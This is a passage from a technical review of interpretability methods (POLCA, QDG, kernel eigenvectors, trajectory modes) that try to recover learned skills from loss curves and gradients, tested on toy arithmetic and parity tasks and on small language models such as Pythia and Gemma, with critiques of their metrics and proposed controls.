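5. Cluster the curves separately for each direction with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves out isolated points.

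To first order, the amount in step 2 for token x and direction b is

(b · ∇L(x; θₜ)) (b · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)),

where θₜ is the list of weights at checkpoint t. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along b, and the second is the distance the weights moved along b.

In the two-weight network from the first section, the Hessian has eigenvectors along w₁ and w₂, so POLCA would choose these directions. Between steps 1 and 2, the loss on input B rose from 0.045 to 0.084. The gradient on B was (0.60, −0.30), and the weights moved by (0.16, 0.21).

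| Change in the loss on B | Along w₁ | Along w₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order formula | 0.096 | −0.063 | 0.033 |
| With the second-order term | 0.114 | −0.075 | 0.039 |
| Actual change | | | 0.039 |

The raw history shows only that B got worse. The split shows that movement along w₂ helped B, but movement along w₁ hurt it by a larger amount.

The first-order formula treats the slope as constant during each interval, which is risky for POLCA because it is designed to select directions in which the slope changes quickly. The second-order term corrects for this change. Calculating the curvature for every token would take a lot of compute, so Kangaslahti and colleagues scale the curvature of the average loss by how much the token's gradient changed relative to the average gradient. If b is still an eigenvector of the Hessian, the corrected formula is equivalent to using the average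 of the token's slopes at the start and end of the interval, which is why the total in the example is exact.

The two directions in the example also cover the whole weight space. POLCA can leave part of each loss change unassigned because it uses only fifty directions in a space of 9.5 million weights.

### Does POLCA find carrying?

The next table compares the purest carry cluster for several kinds of curve. The single-weight version assigns loss changes to the 50 weights that are largest at the end of training.

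| Curves | Best purity | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0.514 | 0.771 |
| Single weights | 0.792 | 0.772 |
| Random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 |
| POLCA, first-order only | 0.948 | 0.767 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 |

Small clusters cannot explain the high purity, because every cluster had to meet a minimum size. The recall implies that POLCA's purest cluster had more than 400 tokens. The next two clusters have purities of 0.946 and 0.903.

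Grouping tokens by their answers wouldn't explain the score either. In the thousands place, the answer is 1 exactly when there is a carry, so a method that grouped tokens this way would seem to have found carrying. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore counted only clusters in which more than 85% of the carries were in the tens or hundreds place. If all input digits are equally likely, the answer in those places is equally likely to be any digit, with or without a carry.

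Other choices do inflate the score. POLCA's best cluster is picked from up to 50 clusterings, whereas the exact loss provides only one. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the clustering settings and the type of direction that worked best on this task, so the addition test is not independent of the method's design.

Dropping outliers and tokens with rising curves removes nearly half of all tokens for each direction. The recall figures leave out the outliers. If carries are as likely to be dropped as other tokens, the purest cluster may contain as few as 40% of all carries.

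The result for random directions is the most informative. Along any one direction, every token's loss is measured over the same distance moved, so tokens differ only in the slopes of their losses. POLCA therefore groups tokens whose gradients have similar components along that direction throughout training. Tokens with similar gradients meet this condition even when the direction is random. In this respect, POLCA is closer to QDG than to clustering raw losses. Most of the gain in purity, from 0.514 to 0.902, comes from splitting the loss at all, and choosing Hessian eigenvectors adds the rest.

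The eigenvectors seem more important for finding late changes. Kangaslahti and colleagues say a cluster has a "hidden breakthrough" if the average time at which its curves' slopes increase most is after step 1,000, when the overall loss is already flat. They found hidden breakthroughs in 35.5% of POLCA's clusters, 3.1% of those from random directions, and none of those from the exact loss.

But every curve has a point where its slope increases most, even if the curve is pure noise. In a run of 10,000 steps, this point would fall near step 5,000 on average for noisy curves, so a cluster of them would also count as a hidden breakthrough. A better measure would require the change in slope to be larger than the changes found in comparable noise.

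A useful control for the carry clusters would be to train the same network on addition without carrying, where 347 + 285 = 522, and keep the carry labels from ordinary addition. The labels would still depend on the input digits, but the network would have no reason to calculate carries. If POLCA still found pure carry clusters, they would reflect the inputs rather than a learned skill.

### Two skills in one curve

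The 32 composed parity tasks from the previous section show why one loss curve can contain two skills. Each task outputs the NAND of its private parity and a parity it shares with seven other tasks, which is 0 if both parities are 1, and 1 otherwise. Minniti and colleagues call this kind of setup hierarchical sparse parity.

The best possible loss depends on which parities the network knows:

- If it knows neither, the answer is 1 three quarters of the time, which gives a loss of 0.81 bits.
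- If it knows one, that parity is 0 half the time and the answer is certainly 1. Otherwise the answer depends entirely on the other parity. The average loss is 0.5 bits.
- If it knows both, the loss is zero.

On the task they show in detail, the pause near 0.5 bits lasted from about step 750 to around step 12,000.

Clustering whole curves can group tasks that have no skill in common. Suppose tasks 1 and 2 share a parity that the network learns at step 1,000, while task 3 uses a different one that the network learns at step 1,100. Each task also has a private parity, which the network learns at step 100 for tasks 1 and 3 and at step 600 for task 2. The curves for tasks 1 and 2 differ by 0.31 bits for 500 steps, while those for tasks 1 and 3 differ by 0.5 bits for only 100 steps. With one checkpoint every 100 steps, the squared differences add up to 0.48 for tasks 1 and 2, but only 0.25 for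 tasks 1 and 3. A clustering algorithm would therefore put task 1 with task 3 instead of task 2.

POLCA could avoid this mistake if learning the two parities moved the weights in different directions. The 32 tasks would be a good test of this because all 36 parities, 32 private and four shared, are known in advance. However, Minniti and colleagues caution that the loss levels follow from the target function. A pause at 0.5 bits shows what the network can predict but doesn't show that it computes two separate parities internally.

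### Recovering skills from a number-naming transformer

Minniti and colleagues' successor to QDG also allows one prediction to depend on several skills. They applied it to their number-naming transformer, which turns 346 into "three hundred forty six". They trained the network, which had three layers and about 29,000 weights, on 300 numbers of up to six digits.

They call the amount by which a training update should help a prediction its priority, and calculate it separately for each layer. The result is a table with one row per prediction and one column per training interval, which they approximate as

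P(e, t) ≈ Σ_q a_q(e) ρ_q(t).

Here a_q(e) is 1 if prediction e needs skill q and 0 if it doesn't, and ρ_q(t) is the skill's learning curve, which can't be negative. The algorithm adds one skill at a time, alternating between adjusting which predictions need the skill and adjusting its curve. It stops when the next skill would explain less than 3% of the layer's original squared priorities.

For example, suppose three predictions have priorities of (4, 0, 0), (4, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 2) over three intervals. The algorithm first finds a skill with the curve (4, 0, 1), needed by predictions 1 and 2. It then finds a skill with the curve (0, 0, 1.5), needed by predictions 2 and 3. The groups are right, but the first curve wrongly shows some learning in the third interval because it includes part of prediction 2's later gain.

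On the number-naming network, the number of candidate skills depends on the stopping threshold, with 13 found at 3% and 22 at 1%. The 13 on/off skills explained 45% to 53% of the variation in priority on held-out numbers, depending on the layer. An ordinary singular value decomposition of the same size, which doesn't require skills to be on or off, explained 75% to 79%. Discrete skills therefore capture a substantial part of the learning, but treating each skill as either needed or not needed considerably reduces the variation explained.

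Minniti and colleagues then built a smaller replacement model around the 13 candidates and trained it to imitate the original network. The two models chose the same next word 84.7% of the time, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time even if their errors had been independent, because both were usually right. The original predicted 93.1% of words correctly and the replacement 86.3%. The replacement got only 45.7% of complete names right, compared with 70.3% for the original.

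To interpret the replacement model, they divided each candidate skill into three components and looked for simple descriptions of when each was active, such as "the previous word is *hundred*". They chose the descriptions on one set of numbers and tested them on another. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Of the 39 components, 23 scored above 0.7, but only 6 of the 13 candidate skills did.

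A score of 0.7 is not much above a trivial baseline. Minniti and colleagues scored a component only on predictions for which its skill was active. On average, 4.66 skills were active per prediction, so about 14 components were eligible, of which about 6 were active. The description "always active" would therefore have a precision of about 44% and a recall of 100%, giving an F1 of about 0.6. The best components scored much higher, including one that marks the end of certain names, which scored 0.99.

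The rules of English number names are known, so a researcher can check whether a component responds to something relevant, such as whether a group of three digits contains a hundreds digit, and can also notice some missing components. For example, the replacement model had no clear component for zeros inside a number, as in 3002, and the original network made its largest errors on such numbers.

The rules describe how the task can be solved, but not how this network solves it. The network got nearly 30% of the held-out names wrong, so it had not fully learned the rules. Minniti and colleagues wrote out a procedure with 20 units, but they used it to train other networks, not to evaluate each of the 13 candidate skills. They deleted connections between skills only in the replacement model, where this reduced accuracy by 8 percentage points. Removing a candidate skill from the original network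 and checking which words the network then gets wrong would provide stronger evidence.

### Skills without a separate trace

If a network learns two skills at the same time, samples that need either skill have similar loss curves, so clustering merges them. This happened to some extent in the number-naming network, where three of the 13 candidates completed nearly all their learning within the first recorded interval. More frequent checkpoints might separate them. Training several times with different mixtures of skills, as *Skill-it!* did in ten runs, could also help, because skills learned together in one run may be learned at different times in another.

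*Skill-it!* also gives a reason to expect the skills for different digits to overlap when a model learns addition. A model reached the same loss on the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when half of its training examples were about the tens digit, although the ones digit doesn't depend on the tens. The planted labels may therefore divide the task into smaller parts than the network learns separately.

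A network can also learn part of a mechanism before any loss changes. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on binary addition and nine other tasks. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. For 16-bit addition, the probes could predict the carry at early positions while the loss was still on its initial plateau.

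The carry also matters for the finished computation. When Naidu and colleagues took a network that had already solved the task and removed the direction encoding the carry, the loss rose from less than a billionth to 0.03. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. This doesn't prove that the early carry signal became part of the final circuit, especially since many early features became harder to read after the loss dropped.

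Methods that cluster raw losses can't find a feature, such as the carry, that forms on a plateau. POLCA could find it if a decrease in loss along one direction were cancelling an increase along another. But if the later layers don't use the carry yet, the loss has little slope along the direction that builds it, so the projected loss will hardly change either.

### Shared timing without a shared skill

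The opposite error is to mistake similar timing for a shared skill. The most obvious cause of similar timing is similar frequency. In Minniti and colleagues' run with 64 separate parities, the network tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. Four further runs gave correlations between −0.63 and −0.77. Two unrelated parities with similar frequencies are therefore likely to have similar loss curves.

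The same pattern occurs in language. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed the losses on a million tokens in five training runs and found that the models learned frequent tokens earlier. The curves were also repeatable. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. This repeatability doesn't show whether the curves reflect skills or just token frequency, because a token's frequency was also nearly the same in every run.

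Difficulty has a similar effect. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, fitted a sigmoid, a smooth step, to each token's loss curve:

ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_end + Δ / (1 + exp(λ(t − τ))).

The loss falls by Δ to a final level ℓ_end, where τ is the midpoint of the fall and λ sets how abrupt it is. The models took longer to learn rare tokens and tokens that required a long stretch of preceding text to predict. When the curves were aligned at τ, their average shapes were almost identical across seven kinds of text, including mathematics and code (cosine similarity of at least 0.999).

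Some of this similarity comes from fitting the same formula to every token. The slopes of two sigmoids whose abruptness differs by 16% have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Still, the result suggests that the shape of a loss curve contains little information about which skill a token needs. If so, clusters of raw curves will mostly reflect when the losses fell, how far they fell and where they ended.

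A synthetic task in the same work shows how clustering loss curves could mislead. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on arithmetic expressions modulo 23, of length 1 to 10. It learned the short expressions first and the long ones last. Clustering the loss curves would probably group the expressions by length, but they all use the same three operations of addition, subtraction and multiplication. The groups might reflect new skills for combining operations, or just the extra difficulty of doing more steps without a mistake.

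A researcher could test whether a cluster reflects frequency by retraining the network after changing how often some of the cluster's samples occur. If the samples depend on one skill, making some of them more common should help the others too. The cluster should split if its samples only happened to have the same frequency, because those made more common would improve earlier. To test whether the cluster reflects difficulty, the researcher could check whether training on some of its samples helps the rest more than it helps samples outside the cluster with the same length and frequency.

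## Do methods that pass toy tests work on language models?

On language models, the methods find patterns that people recognise, such as grammatical categories, but the published tests do not show that these patterns correspond to mechanisms. Four of the methods were run on text by their developers, who each used a different substitute for the known answer.

| Method | Language model | Substitute for the known answer |
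|---|---|---|
| Kernel eigenvectors (Lin) | Gemma-3-270M | Grammar labels for the predicted word |
| Trajectory modes (Honarvar) | Pythia-70M | The trained model's own outputs |
| QDG (Michaud and colleagues) | Smallest Pythia model | Reading the clusters, and an expected distribution of sizes |
| POLCA (Kangaslahti and colleagues) | Three-layer model trained on Wikipedia | Grammar labels chosen after clustering |

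### Grammar labels in Gemma

Lin took 1,024 passages of 64 tokens each from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each of eight parts of speech, such as noun or verb, had 128 passages. For each passage, both the actual next word and the word Gemma predicted had to belong to that part of speech. A tagging program supplied the part-of-speech labels and six finer ones, such as plural and past tense.

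At each of Gemma's 18 layers, Lin computed the kernel for the weights that lead out of the hidden neurons and kept the 25 leading eigenvectors. For each label, Lin chose the best of these 450 candidates on half the passages and scored it on the other half. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a passage with the label ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. As a baseline, Lin applied PCA to the internal activity at each layer and kept the same number of directions.

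The eigenvectors scored higher than PCA on 13 of the 14 labels. They scored 0.994 on nouns, against 0.964 for PCA, and 0.758 on determiners (words like "the" and "my"), against 0.717. The median gap was only 0.03. With about 64 positive passages in the test half, a score near 0.8 has a standard error of about the same size, so the gap on any single label is weak evidence. The consistency of the result is more convincing, because the eigenvectors also scored higher on 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13 labels in three further samples of passages.

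It is less clear that the gradients cause the advantage. In Lin's formulas, this kernel combines the activity of the hidden neurons with a factor for how later layers use those neurons' output. The PCA baseline used the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Applying PCA to the activity of the hidden neurons would show whether the kernel does better because it uses gradients or because it draws on a different part of the network.

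The labels are independent of the method, so comparing eigenvectors against them is a better test than reading the top examples. But the labels describe the predicted word, so a match shows only that an eigenvector follows a category of outputs, which may not correspond to a step in the computation. The same problem arose in modular addition, where every wave in a + b is also a function of the answer. Choosing equal numbers of passages for each part of speech probably made these categories stand out more than they would in ordinary text.

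### How a reconstruction can be accurate and predict nothing correctly

Pythia is a family of language models whose developers released checkpoints throughout training. Honarvar used 51 checkpoints of a version with 70 million weights, which gave 50 weight changes and so 50 modes. Honarvar ranked the modes on 128 passages, then tested them on 128 new ones without changing any settings. The aim was to reconstruct how training had changed the scores of all 50,304 possible next tokens, after subtracting the average change in each passage.

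The table compares modes ranked by their effect on outputs with modes ranked by how far the weights moved along them. "Agreement" is the share of passages in which the reconstruction and the trained model have the same top prediction.

| Modes kept | R², by effect | Agreement, by effect | R², by motion | Agreement, by motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.451 | 0% | 0.121 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.728 | 0% | 0.134 | 8.6% |
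| 20 | 0.967 | 0% | 0.945 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.9998 | 77.3% | 0.9998 | 77.3% |

With 20 modes, R² is 0.967 but the top prediction is never right, because R² pools the errors on all 50,304 tokens.

For example, suppose there are 50,000 tokens and all scores start at zero. In every passage, training raises the scores of the 25,000 common tokens by 10 and lowers the rest by 10. It raises the score of the correct token, which is one of the common ones, by a further 15. A reconstruction that misses only this extra 15 has a squared error of 15² = 225, out of a total squared change of about 5 million. Its R² is above 0.9999, but it gives every common token the same score, so it can't be used to identify the correct one.

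Something similar may happen in Pythia, because learning which tokens are common changes the scores in much the same way in every passage. A simple baseline would predict the same average change for every passage. If this baseline also had a high R², the modes' R² would be little evidence of how the model uses context. Honarvar's controls, which scramble the weights or keep each mode's effect fixed at its initial value, don't test this possibility.

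The errors on likely tokens are very large. Honarvar measured them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the reconstruction's, weighted by the trained model's probabilities. With 20 modes, the divergence was 27.4 nats. Giving all 50,304 tokens the same probability would produce at most ln 50,304 = 10.8 nats, so the reconstruction is worse than a uniform guess by this measure. The trained model's top token was never among the reconstruction's top 50.

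Numerical error explains some but not most of the disagreement. All 50 modes together reproduce the recorded weight changes, so any remaining error comes from estimating the modes' effects between checkpoints. Honarvar first estimated these effects at two points along the straight line between neighbouring checkpoints. Using eight points raised agreement from 77.3% to 97.7%. But with 101 checkpoints, eight points and 80 of the 100 modes, agreement was only 64.1%. The 20 discarded modes contributed little to R² but contained changes that mattered for the prediction.

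The extra checkpoints also raised the number of modes needed for 90% of the output effect from 13 to 21. This number therefore depends on how often the developers saved the model, so it can't be a count of the skills the model learned.

### Reading the clusters

Michaud and colleagues ran QDG on 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats. Most of the 400 clusters each involved predicting a single token, though usually for a coherent reason. One exception contained many different numbers, each continuing a numerical sequence.

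As in sparse parity, examples with the same answer can have similar gradients even if the model uses different mechanisms for them. Michaud and colleagues left the embedding and output weights out of the gradients, but the correct token still affects the gradients of the other weights. A better test would take many examples with the same correct token and check whether QDG separates the token's different uses.

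Gordon and colleagues report separations of this kind using a different method, based on how attention heads respond to changes in the data. Their clusters separate asterisks used for multiplication from those used for formatting. They remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, although this could reflect regularities in the text that every model learns.

Michaud and colleagues also removed tokens that the model could predict by copying an earlier sequence, partly because early experiments suggested that QDG grouped them poorly. These tokens would have made a useful test, since induction, the mechanism behind this copying, is one of the few that researchers partly understand in language models.

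The cluster sizes provide a second, weaker check. Michaud and colleagues expected a slope of −1.08, based on the rate at which loss falls with model size, and measured −1.24. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, cluster size would fall 12-fold at the expected slope and 17-fold at the measured one. The difference between the slopes is within their estimated error of at least 0.2. But the slope of −1 that equal-sized groups would give is even closer to the expected value. The toy test also gives no basis for correcting the measured slope, because the slope was too shallow in that test and is too steep here.

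*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that quanta found after training often do not correspond to interpretable skills. It cites Michaud and colleagues' own work for this and adds no new test.

Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, judged gradient clusters by their usefulness instead. They clustered training examples from the mathematics dataset NuminaMath and trained language models to treat each cluster as a separate way of reasoning. Spreading the attempts at each problem across the clusters improved results by up to 10% over standard training. This suggests that the clusters capture useful differences between solutions, but not that the models use different mechanisms to produce them. A gain alone is also weak evidence that the clusters are the right ones, because random groups sometimes improved results in a number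 puzzle where the researchers knew which of two search strategies each solution followed, though they did not outperform grouping by the true strategy.

### Grammatical clusters from POLCA

Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia and followed its losses on 12,600 tokens. They started with 30 directions and dropped four along which the average loss rose. Of the other 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label.

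The labels are based on the part of speech of each token and of the three tokens before it. A label counts as simple if, at one of these four positions, one or two part-of-speech tags cover at least 70% of the cluster. For example, "a token after punctuation" would qualify.

Random groups would rarely pass this test. If the two most common tags covered 40% of the text, a random cluster of 300 tokens (the minimum size) would almost never reach 70%. However, tokens of the same grammatical type may also have similar frequencies, which can give them similar loss curves. Random directions would be a more useful control for this reason, but Kangaslahti and colleagues report them only for addition, where they did nearly as well as POLCA. On Wikipedia, clustering the undivided losses found only a relatively simple skill, continuing multi-token nouns. That comparison favours POLCA, which had 26 chances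 to find a labelled cluster, while clustering the undivided losses had only one.

Kangaslahti and colleagues then refined the labels by hand, using each cluster's most frequent tokens and the ten examples nearest its centre. For instance, they distinguished nouns that rename another noun, as in "Paris, the capital", from nouns in a list. They made sure the ten examples fitted the label, but acknowledge that the refined labels are hard to verify automatically. Someone who hadn't seen those ten examples could check the label on a random sample of the cluster's other members.

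### Why text is harder

Most tokens seem to be polygenic. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes and found that the loss on a token typically improved at several sizes instead of dropping at one. They restricted QDG to tokens with very low loss, partly because they expected more of these to be monogenic. QDG was therefore tested on the easiest cases, and these tokens contribute little to the average loss. POLCA allows for polygenic tokens. So does the successor to QDG by Minniti and colleagues, but they have not tried it on ordinary text.

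Text also has no known basis. In modular addition, a researcher can compare a whole block of eigenvectors with a family of waves. Without a comparable list of patterns for language, Lin scored eigenvectors one at a time. If a grammatical category is spread over several eigenvectors, scoring them separately will underestimate how well the kernel captures it. POLCA's directions may have a similar problem, since Kangaslahti and colleagues note that each could combine many concepts.

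The Pythia checkpoints were also much further apart, mostly 3,000 or 4,000 steps, compared with 10 or 100 in Honarvar's toy experiments. If a model learns two skills between two consecutive checkpoints, a method can't use their timing to separate them. Fifty weight changes also give at most 50 modes, even if the model has learned hundreds of skills.

Finally, the calculations become expensive:

- **Kernels.** For 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 million weights, storing all the gradients would take 40,000 gigabytes. Lin avoided this with the Lanczos algorithm, which finds the leading eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the kernel without storing it.
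- **Trajectories.** Honarvar's 101 checkpoints took up 28.5 gigabytes. The same number of checkpoints for a model 1,000 times as large would take up about 28,500.
- **QDG.** Comparing 10,000 tokens involves about 50 million pairs and took a few hours on one GPU. A million tokens would involve 10,000 times as many pairs.
- **POLCA.** It needs frequent checkpoints and repeated calculations of the Hessian's eigenvectors. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest using cheaper directions for larger models, since other choices reduced cluster quality only slightly on addition. But random directions found few late changes there, so this saving could remove one of the method's main advantages.

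### Testing the methods on one model

The four tests can't show which method works best on text, because they used different tokens and different standards of success. At least two of the methods could be compared directly. The smallest Pythia model in Michaud and colleagues' experiment has 19 million weights outside its embeddings, which matches the size of Pythia-70M. A researcher could apply QDG to this model, then measure how much each of Honarvar's modes changes the loss on each of the resulting clusters. If both methods find the same skills, each mode should mainly affect a few clusters, and do so more selectively than random combinations of the modes.

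Researchers could test all four methods on induction, where the mechanism is partly known. They would give the model random sequences that repeat, and identify the induction heads by removing attention heads one at a time. A successful method should separate tokens in the repeat from tokens in the first pass, and the separation should weaken when the induction heads are removed. Testing several tokens would ensure the method isn't just grouping examples by the token they predict.
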